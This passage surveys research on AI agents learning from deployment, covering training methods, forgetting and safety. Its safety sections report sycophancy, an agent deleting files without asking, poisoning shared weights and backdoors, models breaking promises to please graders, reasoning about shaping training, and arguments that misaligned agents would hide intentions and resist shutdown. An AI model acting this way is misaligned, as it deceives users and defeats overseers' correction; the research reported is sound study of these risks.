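*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, November 2026) tested this kind of problem in a simulated food wholesaler. An agent buys fruit and vegetables every morning for 90 days. If the shelves are empty, the sales records don't show how many shoppers left with nothing. A restaurant that receives a short delivery may order less over the following weeks. The agent can prevent this by turning on automatic local purchases, which cover any shortfall but cost about two and a half times the wholesale price.

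Only three of 16 leading models made more money on average than a fixed buying rule, which earned $6,412 a quarter. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, earned $7,749, while a program written from wholesalers' own practices earned $10,795. In 323 quarters in which restaurants reacted to short deliveries, nine of the models linked falling orders to their own earlier shortfalls in writing 69 times, but they protected all their restaurant customers within three days only 12 of those times.

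The researchers then trained Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model. They took old runs by stronger models, restored the simulator to a morning between day 60 and day 85, and had Qwen finish the quarter four times from there. Each attempt scored 1 if it earned more than the original run and 0 if it did not or if it crashed. All attempts from a given morning had the same past and the same future chance events, so differences in profit came from what the agent did after that morning.

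Qwen completed a smaller share of attempts when the reward was profit in dollars instead of yes or no, even though a dollar figure seems more informative. The share fell from 100% to 69%, compared with 94% under the yes-or-no reward. A crash counted as a loss of $65,000, so one crash among four attempts made the other three look excellent even when they had gone badly.

On a business it had not seen, the trained model kept its promises to customers more consistently. It withdrew their protection once a quarter on average, compared with 5.8 times for the untrained model. Its average loss was also lower, at $4,495 compared with $5,984, but the standard error of that difference was $1,133, so the improvement could be due to chance. Looking after customers also exposed the model's failure to hold enough stock. It spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, nearly three times as much as GPT-6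 Astra.

The training depended on restarting from the same morning four times, which no real wholesaler can do. This supports using a simulator to practise decisions whose results come later, more than learning them from live use, although real records could help make the simulator accurate.

### When users expose a bad reward

Cursor's engineers expect real users to expose bad rewards. Silver and Sutton similarly say that developers can often correct a misaligned reward by trial and error, just as people change the goals they set for one another when they see someone gaming the system.

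The GPT-4o episode partly supports them. OpenAI's prepared tests had missed the sycophancy, and two days of wide use revealed it. But the earlier A/B test had also involved real users, and their approval was one reason OpenAI released the model. Sycophancy raised the thumbs-up ratings, so those ratings could not expose it. OpenAI had to look at other evidence, and by then the update had reached ChatGPT's users.

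Users are most likely to expose a fault if they can see it, dislike it and many of them soon encounter it. Composer's unnecessary questions met most of these conditions. A false booking confirmation doesn't, since the traveller may learn the truth only at the airport, long after giving a good rating. Flattery that a user enjoys doesn't either. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects comments from people who noticed flattery and then used the chatbot only for practical tasks. Another person wrote, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." If users who dislike flattery stop chatting and those who accept it stay, the average rating may rise while the model gets worse.

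Developers are more likely to catch problems if they measure something the model was not trained to raise. Meta caught the problem with version 12 because it tracked how much people used the product separately from the reward model's score. A travel company could check a sample of its agent's claimed bookings against the airlines' records to find false claims before passengers reach the airport. A health assistant's developer has no such record and may have to follow users for years to learn whether the advice they liked helped them.

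## Methods for turning sessions into weight updates

Most live sessions end without a reliable score, but many contain useful text, such as a correction, an error message or the user's own repair of the work. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several ways to train a model on that text. The simplest method would be to train it to predict every token of the session, as in pretraining. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues against this because people get better at a job by keeping a handful of insights, not by memorising each day word for word. A transcript of the Monday session about the test database would include the agent's failed test runs along with the instruction to restart the database, and the model would learn to reproduce both, so a better method has to separate the lesson from the rest of the transcript.

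### Copying what the user kept

Echo, the method behind Tencent's code completion model, leaves this separation to the user. Dong and colleagues describe a session as a path from a starting state, through the agent's proposal, to the state in which the user finally leaves the work. Training skips the path and teaches the model to go straight from the first state to the last. In code completion the answer is one short piece of text, so this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

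loss = −Σ log P(next token of the final code | code before the cursor, code after it, tokens so far)

The formula leaves out the rejected proposal, so the model learns what the programmer wanted but isn't trained to avoid what it wrote the first time.

With 50,000 examples, the best ratio was one example with no suggestion for every ten with one. A higher share of no-suggestion examples made the model suggest edits too rarely. The team also reduced the number of very short completions, such as closing brackets, which the model could already predict, and of edits that the model had rated very unlikely, which often came from pasting in large blocks.

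Echo's higher acceptance rate among Tencent's programmers came from better data preparation, not from training each version on the use of the previous one. Dong and colleagues also admit that a programmer's final code may be a quick workaround. On projects that last for days, it would be hard to determine automatically which of the agent's many proposals led to the final result.

### Rewriting an answer from the user's reply

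Chat users rarely write out the answer they wanted, but they often say what was wrong with the one they got. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Users tried again and gave some feedback in 26.5% of messages, and expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were new attempts with feedback.

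Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), turns these complaints into training data in four steps:

1. The model summarises a user's past conversations as a short description of what that person likes, called a persona.
2. It rewrites a reply that the user complained about, using the complaint.
3. A reward model that has also read the persona scores both versions, and the software discards any rewrite that scores lower than the original.
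4. Training makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, which maximises

log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺) ÷ π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) ÷ π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the rewrite and y⁻ is the original reply. π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a reply, and π₀ is the probability before training. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly each pair counts. If training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, the value in square brackets rises from 0 to 1.39.

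A second version of the method handles requests that users didn't follow up on. The model writes 64 replies to each request. The reward model, again using the persona, picks the best and worst replies to form a pair.

An AI judge compared a small Llama model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones for 100 users. It preferred Llama's in 32.5% of cases before training, 52.0% after training on rewrites and 51.3% after the second version. But a control model reached 46.3% by training on new answers it had written without seeing the complaints. Roughly 14 points of the 19.5-point gain therefore came from training on real requests, and fewer than six from the users' complaints. Without the reward model's filtering, the gain shrank to 2.5 points.

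The model also learned more from conversations with 1,268 people than from a similar amount of conversation with ten people, which is some evidence that new users add something that more sessions with the same users do not.

Jin and colleagues used fixed logs of ChatGPT conversations. To avoid training on OpenAI's text, they replaced ChatGPT's replies with Llama's but kept the users' messages, so a user may be complaining about a fault that Llama's reply doesn't have. They expect much larger gains from a model that learns from its own conversations, but they did not test one.

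### Training a model to act as if it remembered

RLHI has the model improve an answer after reading a complaint, but loses most of the detail by reducing the result to a pair of answers. On-policy self-distillation keeps more of that detail. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. Here the student and teacher are the same model, except that the teacher has the session in its context.

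The student writes an answer without that context. The teacher then rereads the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position, without writing anything itself. Training minimises

loss = average of (1 ÷ |y|) × Σₜ KL( student(· | x, y before t) ‖ teacher(· | c, x, y before t) )

Here x is the request, c is what the session added, such as a correction, and y is the student's answer, which has |y| tokens. "y before t" is the part of y before position t, and the dot stands for all possible next tokens. Training updates the student and keeps the teacher's probabilities fixed.

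Suppose that on Tuesday a programmer asks the coding agent to run the tests. The agent's first token can be "restart", "test" or "read". The teacher has Monday's session in its context and the student does not.

| First token | Student's probability, p | Teacher's probability, q | log(q ÷ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| restart | 0.1 | 0.8 | +2.08 |
| test | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.08 |
| read | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

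The divergence at this position is the sum of p × log(p ÷ q):

0.1 × (−2.08) + 0.8 × 2.08 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 1.46

If an update changes the student's probabilities to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the divergence falls to 0.32. If it reached zero, the student would restart the database as often as the teacher does, without having read Monday's session.

*On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) explains that the last column of the table works like the advantage in a policy gradient. The update reinforces tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does, and suppresses the others. Each token gets its own advantage. If the agent wrote "test" followed by 200 tokens of sensible log analysis, a failing score in ordinary RL would penalise all 201 tokens equally. Self-distillation would penalise "test" and could leave most of the analysis alone.

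The denser signal adds no new facts about the job, because the teacher has only the model's existing knowledge and the contents of the session. If Monday's programmer was wrong about the database, the student will learn the mistake as precisely as it would a correct fact. In Patel's picture of late 2027, user feedback provides a check on such mistakes. A user works with the model for a week and then gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the base model learns from the session only if it gets a thumbs-up.

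Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared several training signals. A student whose teacher saw a step-by-step critique of the student's reasoning scored 16.11 percentage points higher than one trained with a single right-or-wrong reward, and 5.27 points higher than one whose teacher saw the reference solution. The critique changed the probabilities mainly where the reasoning had failed. But a critic model wrote the critique, so some of the advantage may come from what the critic added rather than from the density of the signal. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) also points out that a context can increase the disagreement between teacher and student without making the update more useful.

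### The user's next message as the teacher's context

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) applies self-distillation to ordinary chats, using the user's next message as c. In one example, the model drafts an email and the user asks for a more formal version. Words such as "Hey" and "Quick" become much less likely when the model is given this request, so the update penalises them. When the next message is an unrelated multiplication problem, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing. The method therefore doesn't need a reward model to identify which messages are feedback.

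They trained four small models on about 50,000 exchanges from a part of WildChat that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved a little on every benchmark, including from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. Qwen3-4B gained more on that test, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard mathematics and coding requests. Training Qwen3-8B on random, unfiltered conversations also helped, but by less, and it slightly lowered the model's score on the hard requests.

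Supervised fine-tuning on the logged replies from the same conversations cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%. It trained the model to imitate replies that users had complained about, many of them from older models. The main result is also limited because users were reacting to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not to the models trained on their reactions.

The results on individual users are more striking. In one test, a simulated user wanted short, casual summaries for beginners. A judge preferred the updated model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% after 200. The updated model matched or beat a version that had the user's full profile in its prompt. When the user's preferences were reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new ones.

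If this holds for real people, private weights could learn a style from far less data than accept and reject signals would need. However, the simulated user had one clear preference and commented on every summary, while a real person might complain once, rewrite the second summary by hand and give up on the third. The same model, Qwen3-8B, played both the user and the judge.

### Turning sessions into lessons

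A developer often receives a record of a session but can't enter the customer's systems to try anything again. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, designed a method for this situation at Microsoft. Online Experiential Learning (OEL) has four steps:

1. The released model works in the user's environment, and software records its actions and the text that comes back.
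2. On the developer's servers, the model reads these sessions one after another and adds general lessons to a growing list. It does this ten times with different random seeds, which produces ten lists.
3. The software takes a second set of sessions and cuts each one off just before an action. The model writes its next action without the lessons, while a frozen copy of it rereads that action with one of the lists in context. Training then reduces the divergence between the two, with the list as c.
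4. The developer releases the updated model, and the cycle starts again.

The model writes only one action from each recorded point, so nobody has to run the environment during training. But training then provides no information about what the new action would have led to.

The researchers tested OEL on two text games without telling the models the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player must cross a grid of nine squares without falling into either of two holes. In Sokoban, the player must push a box to a target. The table gives the share of games that each of two small models won.

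| Model and game | Without lessons | Lessons in context | Lessons in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |

Claims for weight updates need a comparison like this one, which used the same lessons as notes and as training material. Training worked better both times. Dong, Ye and colleagues think the training also taught the model from the second set of sessions, which the teacher had never been given as lessons. Raw transcripts did much worse than lessons, raising Sokoban wins to 10.9% in context and only 7.8% after training, which supports Patel's objection to memorising the day. Lessons from a larger model also helped Qwen3-1.7B less than its own lessons did, with 22.7% of games won after training.

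OEL uses no numerical reward, but the text of its games shows whether a move reached the goal or ended in a hole. A model gets no such feedback when a customer closes the window without comment. Every OEL session also followed the same hidden rules, and each round used 1,280 or 6,400 samples. One company's staff might take a long time to produce that many sessions on a task whose rules are as consistent as a game's.

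### A second attempt at the same task

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, kept the score and added written reflection. The model attempts a task and receives a score and some text from the environment. If it did badly, it writes a note on what to change and tries the task again with the note in context. RL then trains both attempts and the note, which earns the score of the second attempt. Finally, the model learns to produce successful second attempts from the task alone:

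loss = −[1 if the second attempt scored above 0, otherwise 0] × log π(second attempt | task)

On Sokoban, Qwen3-4B reached an average reward of 0.87 out of 1, compared with 0.06 for ordinary RL using about the same amount of compute. Olmo 3 7B reached 0.20, compared with 0.04. Gains were smaller on questions that require several searches, where Qwen scored 0.56 compared with 0.45, and Olmo scored 0.50 compared with 0.47.

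Reflection explains only part of the Sokoban result. Qwen still scored 0.59 when it was given its first attempt and a general instruction to improve but wrote no note, so about two-thirds of the gain came from trying again. The method also keeps a memory of notes that worked, but on Sokoban this made no difference to Qwen's score and slightly lowered Olmo's. Shi and colleagues suspect that early wrong notes stayed in the memory and misled later attempts.

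Live use seldom allows a second attempt like this, although a user may let an agent redraft a report.

### Real users and stand-ins

All of this research aims at learning from deployment, but much of it uses other data in place of deployment.

| Method | Sessions used for training | Test of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | Real programmers' edits | Whether programmers accepted suggestions in the product |
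| RLHI | Real ChatGPT users' messages with new replies from Llama; simulated users for mathematics | AI judges, benchmarks and ten human raters |
| Self-distillation from the next message | Real ChatGPT conversations; simulated users for personal style | AI judges and benchmarks |
| OEL | Two text games | New maps of the same games |
| Experiential RL | Two text games and a question-answering benchmark | Automatic scores on the same kinds of task |

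Of the five, only Echo both learned from people using a product and measured the effect on them. It also has the simplest training method. The two methods that ran on text games learned from their own attempts, as a deployed agent would, but no person depended on the outcome.

### After the first error

Self-distillation has a weakness that matters most in long sessions. Suppose the agent wrongly decides at token 50 that the calendar bug is in the display code, and writes 400 more tokens on that assumption. The teacher has seen the right fix, but at token 51 it has to judge the continuation of an answer already about the wrong file. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, call this prefix failure. The teacher's probabilities split between continuing the mistaken answer and breaking off with a word such as "Wait".

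The formula handles this badly because it weights every token by the student's own probability. If the student would write "Wait" 1% of the time and the teacher half the time, the correction gets a weight of only 0.01. Even if the student learns to write "Wait", it is not trained on the teacher's probabilities for what should come after it. The recorded answer continues discussing the display code, so at the next position the teacher gives "Wait" a high probability again.

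To fix this, they have the teacher read the whole attempt and write a corrected version that stays close to the student's own reasoning. Training then compares the student and teacher on this version. They tested the method on five sets of competition mathematics problems, with a reference solution in the teacher's context. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy across the five sets.

| Training | Average accuracy |
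|---|---|
| None | 41.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the reference solutions | 43.6% |
| Ordinary self-distillation | 47.2% |
| RL with a right-or-wrong score | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation on corrected attempts | 50.1% |

A denser training signal does not guarantee faster learning. Ordinary self-distillation, which gives a signal for every token, did worse than RL with one score per attempt. The corrected version beat RL by only about one point, and it relied on worked solutions that live users rarely supply.

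Other repairs interfere less with the student's text. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher writes only a critique, and the student rewrites its own answer after the last error. *Pass the Baton* (2026) also lists methods that cut off every attempt at a fixed length, because the student learns little from the later tokens.

The weakness may be worst on the sessions a developer most wants to learn from, those where the model fails. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distilled a larger model into a small one using only mathematics problems that the small model often failed. The small model's accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even as its probabilities moved closer to the larger model's. The same software raised another small model's accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2% on easier problems.

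The main test had 30 problems, and three repeats of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points, so the size of the harm is very uncertain. Most of these teachers were also given no solution or correction. A teacher given a user's complaint would have more information. With the worked solution in context, the small model itself did far better on problems it had previously missed, but it was hard to train that improvement into the weights.

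### Forgetting and the loss of plasticity

All of these methods change weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so they risk catastrophic forgetting. Learning a company's database procedure could make the model worse at French or arithmetic. Evidence from 2025 suggests that the choice of training data affects how much a model forgets.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models that were learning to follow instructions, answer general knowledge questions or do arithmetic. RL matched or exceeded supervised fine-tuning on the new task and damaged older skills less. They traced this advantage to RL's use of on-policy data rather than to the KL penalty that keeps an RL model near its starting point. Approximately on-policy data also helped, so a developer may still benefit from training on logs that are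 a few hours old.

*RL's Razor* (2025) found that how much a model forgets can be predicted from how far its probabilities on the new task move from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. Suppose a model already solves a problem in its own way 20% of the time and in the textbook's way 1% of the time. RL mostly finds and reinforces the first way, and a model that always used it would have a KL divergence of log(1 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 1.6 from the original. If supervised training taught the model to always use the textbook's way, the success rate would be the same, but the divergence would be log(1 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 4.6, so the model would forget more.

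Self-distillation shares this protection when the student writes the answers. Dong, Ye and colleagues compared OEL with a version where the teacher wrote them. OEL won more games and largely kept its score on a separate instruction-following test, while the other version's score declined steadily. Kleine Buening and colleagues taught a model three compatible preferences in turn over 1,500 exchanges with a simulated user, and it kept the earlier ones. Echo has less protection because it trains on text that programmers wrote, though a model that only completes code has fewer other skills to lose.

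A network can also lose the ability to learn, even if it retains everything it has learned so far. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. One cause is that some units stop responding to any input. A unit that always outputs zero has no effect on the error, so training no longer changes it. These units accumulate over many tasks, so less of the network can learn new material.

*Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., 2023) proposes a remedy called continual backpropagation. It trains the network as usual but tracks how useful each unit is, and regularly gives a small fraction of the least useful units new random weights. This keeps some units as ready to learn as they were at the start. It also carries a small risk of forgetting, since even a little-used unit may hold something that matters later.

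The experiments with language models were too short to show whether deployment learning would need such a remedy. OEL ran for only two or three rounds. A model updated every five hours, as Composer is, would go through about 1,750 updates in a year if its developer didn't restart from a new base model. Developers usually do restart when a better base model becomes available, but an agent learning from a single unbroken stream never would.

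### Dreaming

Like self-distillation, the method Patel calls dreaming aims to get more out of scarce experience, but it is more speculative. A model would build practice environments from what it encountered in use, rehearse in them many times, and update its weights on the results. Patel imagines a coding agent using a huge amount of compute to train in a copy of the user's environment, instead of the little it now uses to summarise a long session.

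Patel cites as a precedent EfficientZero, a game-playing program that came out a couple of years after AlphaZero. According to him, it would probably beat a person at an Atari game new to both if each had two hours with it. The program simulates dozens of steps for each one it takes in the real game, so it needs little real experience but a great deal of computing.

Patel accepts that simulating the world is much harder than simulating a game. An Atari game is small, with fixed rules and a visible score, and two hours of play reveal much of how it works. After Monday's session, the coding agent could build a container with a fake database that hangs unless someone restarts it, and practise there a thousand times. But that simulation would be based on the agent's own explanation of the problem. If the real database hangs only when two people run tests at once, the agent will learn to restart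 it unnecessarily, and nothing in the simulation will correct the mistake. A developer could limit the damage by checking each simulation against later sessions, for instance by testing whether the fake database predicts when the real one will hang.

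## Safety when the model keeps changing

An update that teaches an agent to restart a database unnecessarily wastes a few minutes, but it also changes the weights that determine whether the agent refuses a dangerous request or admits a mistake. Developers test a single checkpoint before release, and Composer's users may be working with a different one five hours later.

In Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the computer scientist Yejin Choi says that machine learning courses treat mixing training with testing as "almost a sin". She warns that if a model keeps learning after release, its earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 conference keynote, points out that many methods for making models safe also assume a single base model that stays the same.

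In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel says he knows of little research on how to keep a model safe through constant updates. The model would have to keep resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass its safeguards, and never become deceptive. He compares the problem to raising children, who go out, learn new things and sometimes fall for a crazy ideology, and whose parents can only hope to have given them enough common sense.

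### Traits that nobody rewarded

A model's safeguards can weaken even if nobody attacks them. RL makes high-scoring responses more likely, and with them anything else those responses have in common. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. For a trait that shows in the model's output, one update changes the average level by

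change in trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance, Cov, is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to become more likely.

Suppose a coding agent deletes files without asking in 30% of its sessions, and finishes slightly more tasks in those sessions because it doesn't wait for an answer. An update multiplies the probability of those sessions by 1.07 and that of the others by 0.97. If s is 1 for deleting without asking and 0 otherwise, the covariance is

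0.3 × 1.07 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.021

so the share rises to 32.1%. If every later update shifted the odds by the same factor, it would reach 53% after ten updates, or about two days on Composer's schedule.

The researchers trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Real users are often right about their own work, so training on live outcomes could teach a model to defer to them in a similar way. A model that could do the arithmetic itself would gain less from following suggestions, so the effect may be smaller in stronger models.

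The equation closely matched the changes that Soubki and colleagues measured. To use it, a developer needs only to score a set of responses for a trait and calculate each response's probability under the old and new weights. This makes it practical to monitor traits between checkpoints, but only traits the developer has thought of.

Agents can also become less safe without any change to their weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) studied agents that improve themselves through use, including some built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model. Safety training became less effective as the agents accumulated memories, and the agents sometimes introduced security flaws when they made and reused their own tools. A developer who freezes the weights for safety therefore still has to test the agent together with its accumulated memories.

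### Users who corrupt a shared model

When a user talks an ordinary chatbot into saying something vile, the damage is usually confined to that session. If the developer trains shared weights on the session, the damage can spread to every user. Transformer suggests bad actors could easily make a model racist if it updated on every piece of feedback. Patel also worries about backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests would probably miss them because the tests don't contain the trigger.

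*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user who could only write prompts and rate the answers could change what a model told other people after it was trained on those ratings. The changes included false facts and insecure coding habits. These were research training runs, so they do not show how well the attack would work against a company's filters.

A large number of honest users gives some protection against fake ratings, but less on topics that few people rate. Suppose 50 fake accounts submit 20 ratings each. Those 1,000 ratings hardly matter among 400 million. But if they all concern an obscure software package that honest users rate only 100 times in the same period, they make up 91% of its ratings. Deployment learning also has the most to offer in rare cases like this, because other training data covers them least.

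A developer could limit how much each account can influence training, or wait until several unrelated users report the same thing before training on it. Both precautions would also slow learning from an honest expert who is the only person to have encountered a problem. Separate weights for each customer would keep both the damage and the useful lessons from reaching other customers.

### Experiments on real people

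An RL agent finds out the results only of actions it tries, so to find a better method than its current one, it has to try something with an uncertain outcome. Researchers call this exploration. Silver and Sutton look forward to real-world exploration that discovers behaviours "radically different from human priors", but an experiment that fails in live use affects real people.

Suppose a health assistant gives ten million users one recommendation a day, and one in a thousand of those recommendations is an experiment, which makes 10,000 experiments a day. If one experiment in a thousand injures someone, the assistant injures about ten people a day. A trial of 1,000 such experiments before release would have a 37% chance of finding no injuries (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The assistant's users also may not know that today's advice is an experiment, whereas people in a drug trial have agreed to take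 part.

Practice can also cost money. Even after training, the model that Bansal and colleagues put in charge of a simulated food wholesaler lost money at a business that was new to it. A real owner would have paid for those losses and for the earlier practice.

Developers can reduce the harm by letting people approve an action first, as Meta's advertisers do when they choose an ad's text, or by letting people intervene, as Physical Intelligence's operators could by taking over from a robot. An agent could also experiment only with actions it can undo, but it would then learn little about irreversible ones, such as sending a payment, where good judgment matters most.

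### Private data in shared weights

A user can delete a colleague's salary from an agent's notes, but there is no equivalent line to delete once the model has learned the salary in its weights. Self-distillation is a particular risk here because it trains the model to behave as if the session were still in its context.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a language model can reproduce private text from its training data. They recovered 604 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and some contained people's names and contact details. Some of the passages had appeared in only one training document.

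GPT-2 learned by predicting text, and a page of text contains far more information than a thumbs-up. But reinforcement learning on a thumbs-up makes the whole response more likely, including any salary it mentions. How often a stranger could then retrieve that salary depends on the training method and on how many similar examples the model sees.

Developers can help protect privacy by removing personal details from the logs, as Microsoft AI does with Copilot's. They can also limit each person's influence on an update and add random noise, a method called differential privacy. This hides individual facts but also makes it harder for the model to learn from rare cases. Deleting what a model has learned from someone's data is difficult after training. If a user withdraws consent after a thousand updates, every checkpoint since the model learned from their data builds on that learning, so the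 surest remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain without the data.

Customers may also find it hard to refuse training on their sessions. Patel expects laboratories to subsidise users who allow it, and perhaps to withhold their best models from companies that don't.

### Would the agent notice that it was causing harm?

Silver and Sutton accept that experiential learning will increase some risks. People will have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods, and agents that do not reason in human terms may be harder to understand. But Silver and Sutton also expect some safety benefits.

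"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that one safety benefit of continued learning is that an agent can adapt when the world changes, for example during a pandemic or after a piece of hardware fails. A fixed system may carry on as before. The paper adds that the agent could recognise when its behaviour is causing people concern or distress, and change it.

They also argue that people can often correct a faulty reward before it does great harm. Their example is an old thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources. They say signs of human concern would change the agent's reward long before that happened.

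Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied within weeks in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful AI will probably come from RL agents, but argues that nobody has specified a reward that would make one care about people. An agent rewarded for a user's steps could score well by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. If the reward also took signs of distress into account, the agent could gain by changing or coercing the person showing them. He thinks a second level that adjusts the mixture of reward signals doesn't help if every possible mixture leads a powerful agent to do something terrible.

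Byrnes accepts that trial and error works today. Developers train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. He expects this to keep working, and to make money, until agents can plan well enough to anticipate the correction. An agent whose goals differ from its developers' would then treat being switched off as an obstacle and hide its intentions. Noticing human distress would help such an agent avoid suspicion but would not by itself give it a reason to stop.

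Silver had already said on a DeepMind podcast that he did not claim to have the answers and that making this approach safe would take an enormous amount of research. A commenter on Byrnes's essay was more hopeful, arguing that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable agents, because an agent that games its reward will write papers that look good but are wrong. Byrnes answered that customers can wait to reward the agent until they are sure its work has succeeded. That would be enough to produce a profitable agent, but the agent would still be working for the reward and might seize control of it if it could.

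His argument applies most directly to agents that get their abilities mainly from RL. He thinks today's language models are different because they learned from human text and mostly inherited human tendencies, so their apparent kindness is some evidence of how they will behave. An agent that started as a language model and then learned from deployment would begin with those tendencies, but a great deal of further RL could weaken them. His follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2*, adds that open-ended autonomous learning would bring severe alignment problems of its own.

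RL can also strengthen good behaviour. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment that used realistic scenarios to train a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The model improved on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, which also became better at resisting prompts that gave it a harmful persona, but they found much weaker effects on two newer models. These results are evidence against the idea that RL must erode a model's values, but they don't show whether the model behaves well because of those values or because it has learned what its graders like.

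### Models that learn to please the grader

A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, the model behaves exactly like one that tries to do what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart by changing the model's beliefs.

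The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took early and late checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They fine-tuned another copy of each on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave every copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

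| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On average across 14 coding tests, the model also shifted further towards the grader as training went on, though the trend varied from test to test. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

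RL can make a model seek reward, but it doesn't always do so. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post from early 2026, uses a toy mathematical model to suggest that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely. In December, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a way to test such arguments by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

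Training on more kinds of task might favour a general habit of working out what the grader will check over good habits specific to each task. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 attempts. If these cover ten kinds of task, the model practises each 1,000 times and can learn good habits specific to it, but if they cover 1,000 kinds, it practises each only ten times. The model can practise the general habit in all 10,000 attempts either way, so that habit's relative advantage grows as the number of kinds increases.

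Deployment is the most varied form of training. A model that had learned what earns a thumbs-up could use that knowledge in tax questions, recipes and code alike, and past sycophancy in models shows that users sometimes approve of poor work. Adding more variety might not solve the problem. Developers usually fix a wrong lesson by training on examples where it earns a low score, but as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly predicts its grader never gets the low score.

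This hypothesis is far from proof that deployment learning would produce reward-seekers. Variety should favour any strategy that works everywhere, including finding out what the user needs. *Physics of RL* also assumes that reasoning about reward gives the model an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. It describes several of its other assumptions as unrealistic. In a simulation, an agent may find the grading program in a nearby folder, whereas a live user's reaction is noisy and hard to predict. Thinking about the grader could therefore help less with live users than in simulation. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without measuring reward-seeking in a model before and after live training.

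Some models also appear to consider how training will change them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely later. In the paper's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals its developers would approve of. A model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and pursue those goals after release. With deployment learning, such a model would have no clear end of training to wait for, but every session would give it a chance to influence its future weights.

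### Rules for a model that never stands still

A single safety check before release is less informative when the model keeps changing afterward. Patel argues that governments should not lock in rules around release, because it will stop being a distinct stage once a model learns from millions of sessions every day.

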